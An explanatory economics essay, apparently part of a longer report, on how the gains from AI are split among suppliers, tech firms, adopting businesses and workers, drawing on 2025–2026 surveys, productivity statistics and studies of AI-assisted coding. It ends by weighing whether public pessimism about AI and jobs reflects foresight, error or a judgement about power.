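Businesses have different interests in AI, but governments promise them gains as if they were one group. A shop that uses AI wants lower fees than the company selling it wants to charge. Chipmakers and electricity producers profit when AI systems are built and run, even if the companies that sell or use those systems don't.

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown to $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). This revenue doesn't guarantee profit, because AI is expensive to provide. Figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) put the combined capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at up to about $740 billion. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. The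 Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning more cash is leaving than coming in. Their shareholders have not yet received the gains they hope for from this spending.

Most of that spending buys chips, servers, buildings and power equipment, so suppliers have the most certain gains so far. They get paid even if a data centre's owner never earns back the cost, but their gains would stop quickly if buyers lost confidence. INSEE warns that a sharp correction would have a major impact on the American economy, though it cites the International Monetary Fund's view that the risk of overinvestment is lower than in the dot-com boom. Households near a data centre may pay for some of the boom through their electricity bills.

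Businesses that only use AI have gained much less. In Genre and Parpais' survey, 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. Over 80% of firms with 500 or more employees used it, compared with 64% of those with 20 to 49. Many users were only experimenting, and most used AI in support functions rather than in making what they sell. The survey excludes firms with fewer than 20 employees. Canada's figure of 12% is far lower partly because it is based on a narrower definition of use.

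Firms that adopt AI tend to be doing well, but it is hard to know whether AI is the reason. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew with some uses, such as computer security, and fell with others, such as administrative work. In a euro-area survey described by the Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may have helped these firms grow, or growing firms may have had the money and confidence to try it. An adopter can also grow by taking customers from a competitor that did not adopt, in which case the whole economy gains less than the adopter does.

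National statistics show no obvious surge in productivity. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). AI may still have had an effect, since productivity might have grown more slowly without it.

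### More code, but not many more releases

A study of programmers helps to explain how AI can transform a task without doing much for the business. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But the order gave developers a reason to split their work into more and smaller changes, so the amount of useful work may not have doubled.

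Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A gap this large can arise because writing code is only part of producing a release. A team might spend ten weeks on each release, four writing code and six deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the team write code 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%, the coding takes about a week and a half and the release about seven and a half weeks. The team then produces roughly 35% more releases a year. To do much better, it would have to speed up the other six weeks of work.

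Each party along this chain gains differently. The AI company collects its fee for all the extra code. The employer gets somewhat more software, but may not sell more of it if customers have no time for more apps. The developer produces more, but may get the same pay. The employer and the developer could therefore both be right if they told a pollster that someone else was benefiting from AI.

### Whether worry follows the effects

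People who fear for their jobs are not always those whose jobs have been affected. In Groundwork's survey, low earners were more likely than high earners to expect AI to replace their job, but the measured falls are in exposed occupations, which more often require a degree. So workers seem to be wrong about who is most at risk, at least for now. Low earners may be thinking of future machines, or of how little they could fall back on. Few workers with only a high school education expected AI to improve their own job, and this looks accurate, since many of them never use it at work.

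Age fits better, because Gallup's surveys show adults under 30 turning against AI more sharply than any other age group between 2024 and 2026, and the gap in young people's employment widened over part of that period. However, Gallup asked about harm in general, and most people under 30 are older than the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll study or work in less exposed jobs. They may have turned against AI because of deepfakes or homework. The evidence would be stronger if young people in exposed occupations had turned against AI sooner than young electricians and nurses.

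The public's view of who gains roughly passes the level test, since owners and suppliers seem to be ahead of workers. But the labour share had been falling for half a century, so anyone who assumed the trend would continue would have got this right without knowing anything about AI.

### Foresight, error or a judgement about power

Pessimism about AI and jobs was common before anyone had measured a large effect. In Ehret's 2019 experiment, people in all five countries were more inclined to ban an algorithm that threatened employment. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. A year later, its economists concluded that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

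One interpretation is that the public correctly predicted AI's effect on jobs. Hiring of young people fell in several countries in the occupations that AI does best, and in America the gap is still growing. Economists will always notice such changes late because they need years of data to tell a trend from a bad year, while a receptionist can see that a program now answers the phone. Employers in France expect to have slightly fewer staff within three years, and a 20-year forecast of fewer jobs could easily come true. Yet the public does not have a good record of forecasting AI. Todd found that it was among the groups that most underestimated how fast AI would advance, so people who expected weak AI and large job losses were not reasoning from an accurate picture of what AI could do.

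Another possibility is that people are making the old mistake of overestimating how much unemployment a new technology will cause. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, recalls that a decade ago researchers put 35–42% of the labour force at high risk of automation, but employers rarely automated everything they could. American unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared, although hiring had stalled. Earlier technologies destroyed many occupations but left more people employed at higher real wages. People notice the jobs that disappear but cannot picture the ones that do not exist yet. However, this argument depends on AI affecting employment as earlier machines did. That pattern would break if AI could also do the new jobs, and four years is a short time in which to find out. Most poll respondents were also not claiming that mass unemployment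 had already arrived.

The remaining interpretation is that people were saying who gets to decide what happens when work becomes cheaper, rather than forecasting technology, and they assumed it would not be them. This explains why the pessimism came before the evidence and why so few workers expected most of the benefit to go to workers. It also fits how employers have adjusted. They have mostly kept existing staff and hired fewer newcomers, who have no contract, no union and nobody inside the company to speak for them. Just Capital's survey gives some support, since executives would assign almost twice as much of the gains from AI to shareholders as to training workers.

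This last view explains people's answers about shares of the gains better than their answers about the number of jobs. Nigerians were the most hopeful about jobs in Pew's survey, but Nigerian employees are unlikely to have the most power over their employers. American graduates were far more hopeful than other workers about what AI would do to their own job, which suggests that people also think about the work itself. Nobody can yet tell whether expectations of widespread job loss are foresight or error. A judgement about power seems to be the best explanation for expectations about who gains, and the measurements so far give people little reason to change that judgement.

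Researchers could test the three interpretations against each other by showing one group the evidence that total employment has held up, and another a binding agreement that gives employees a fixed share of whatever their company saves with AI. If people were mistaken about the facts, the employment figures should make them more optimistic. If their concern is power, they should respond strongly to the agreement but little to the figures.
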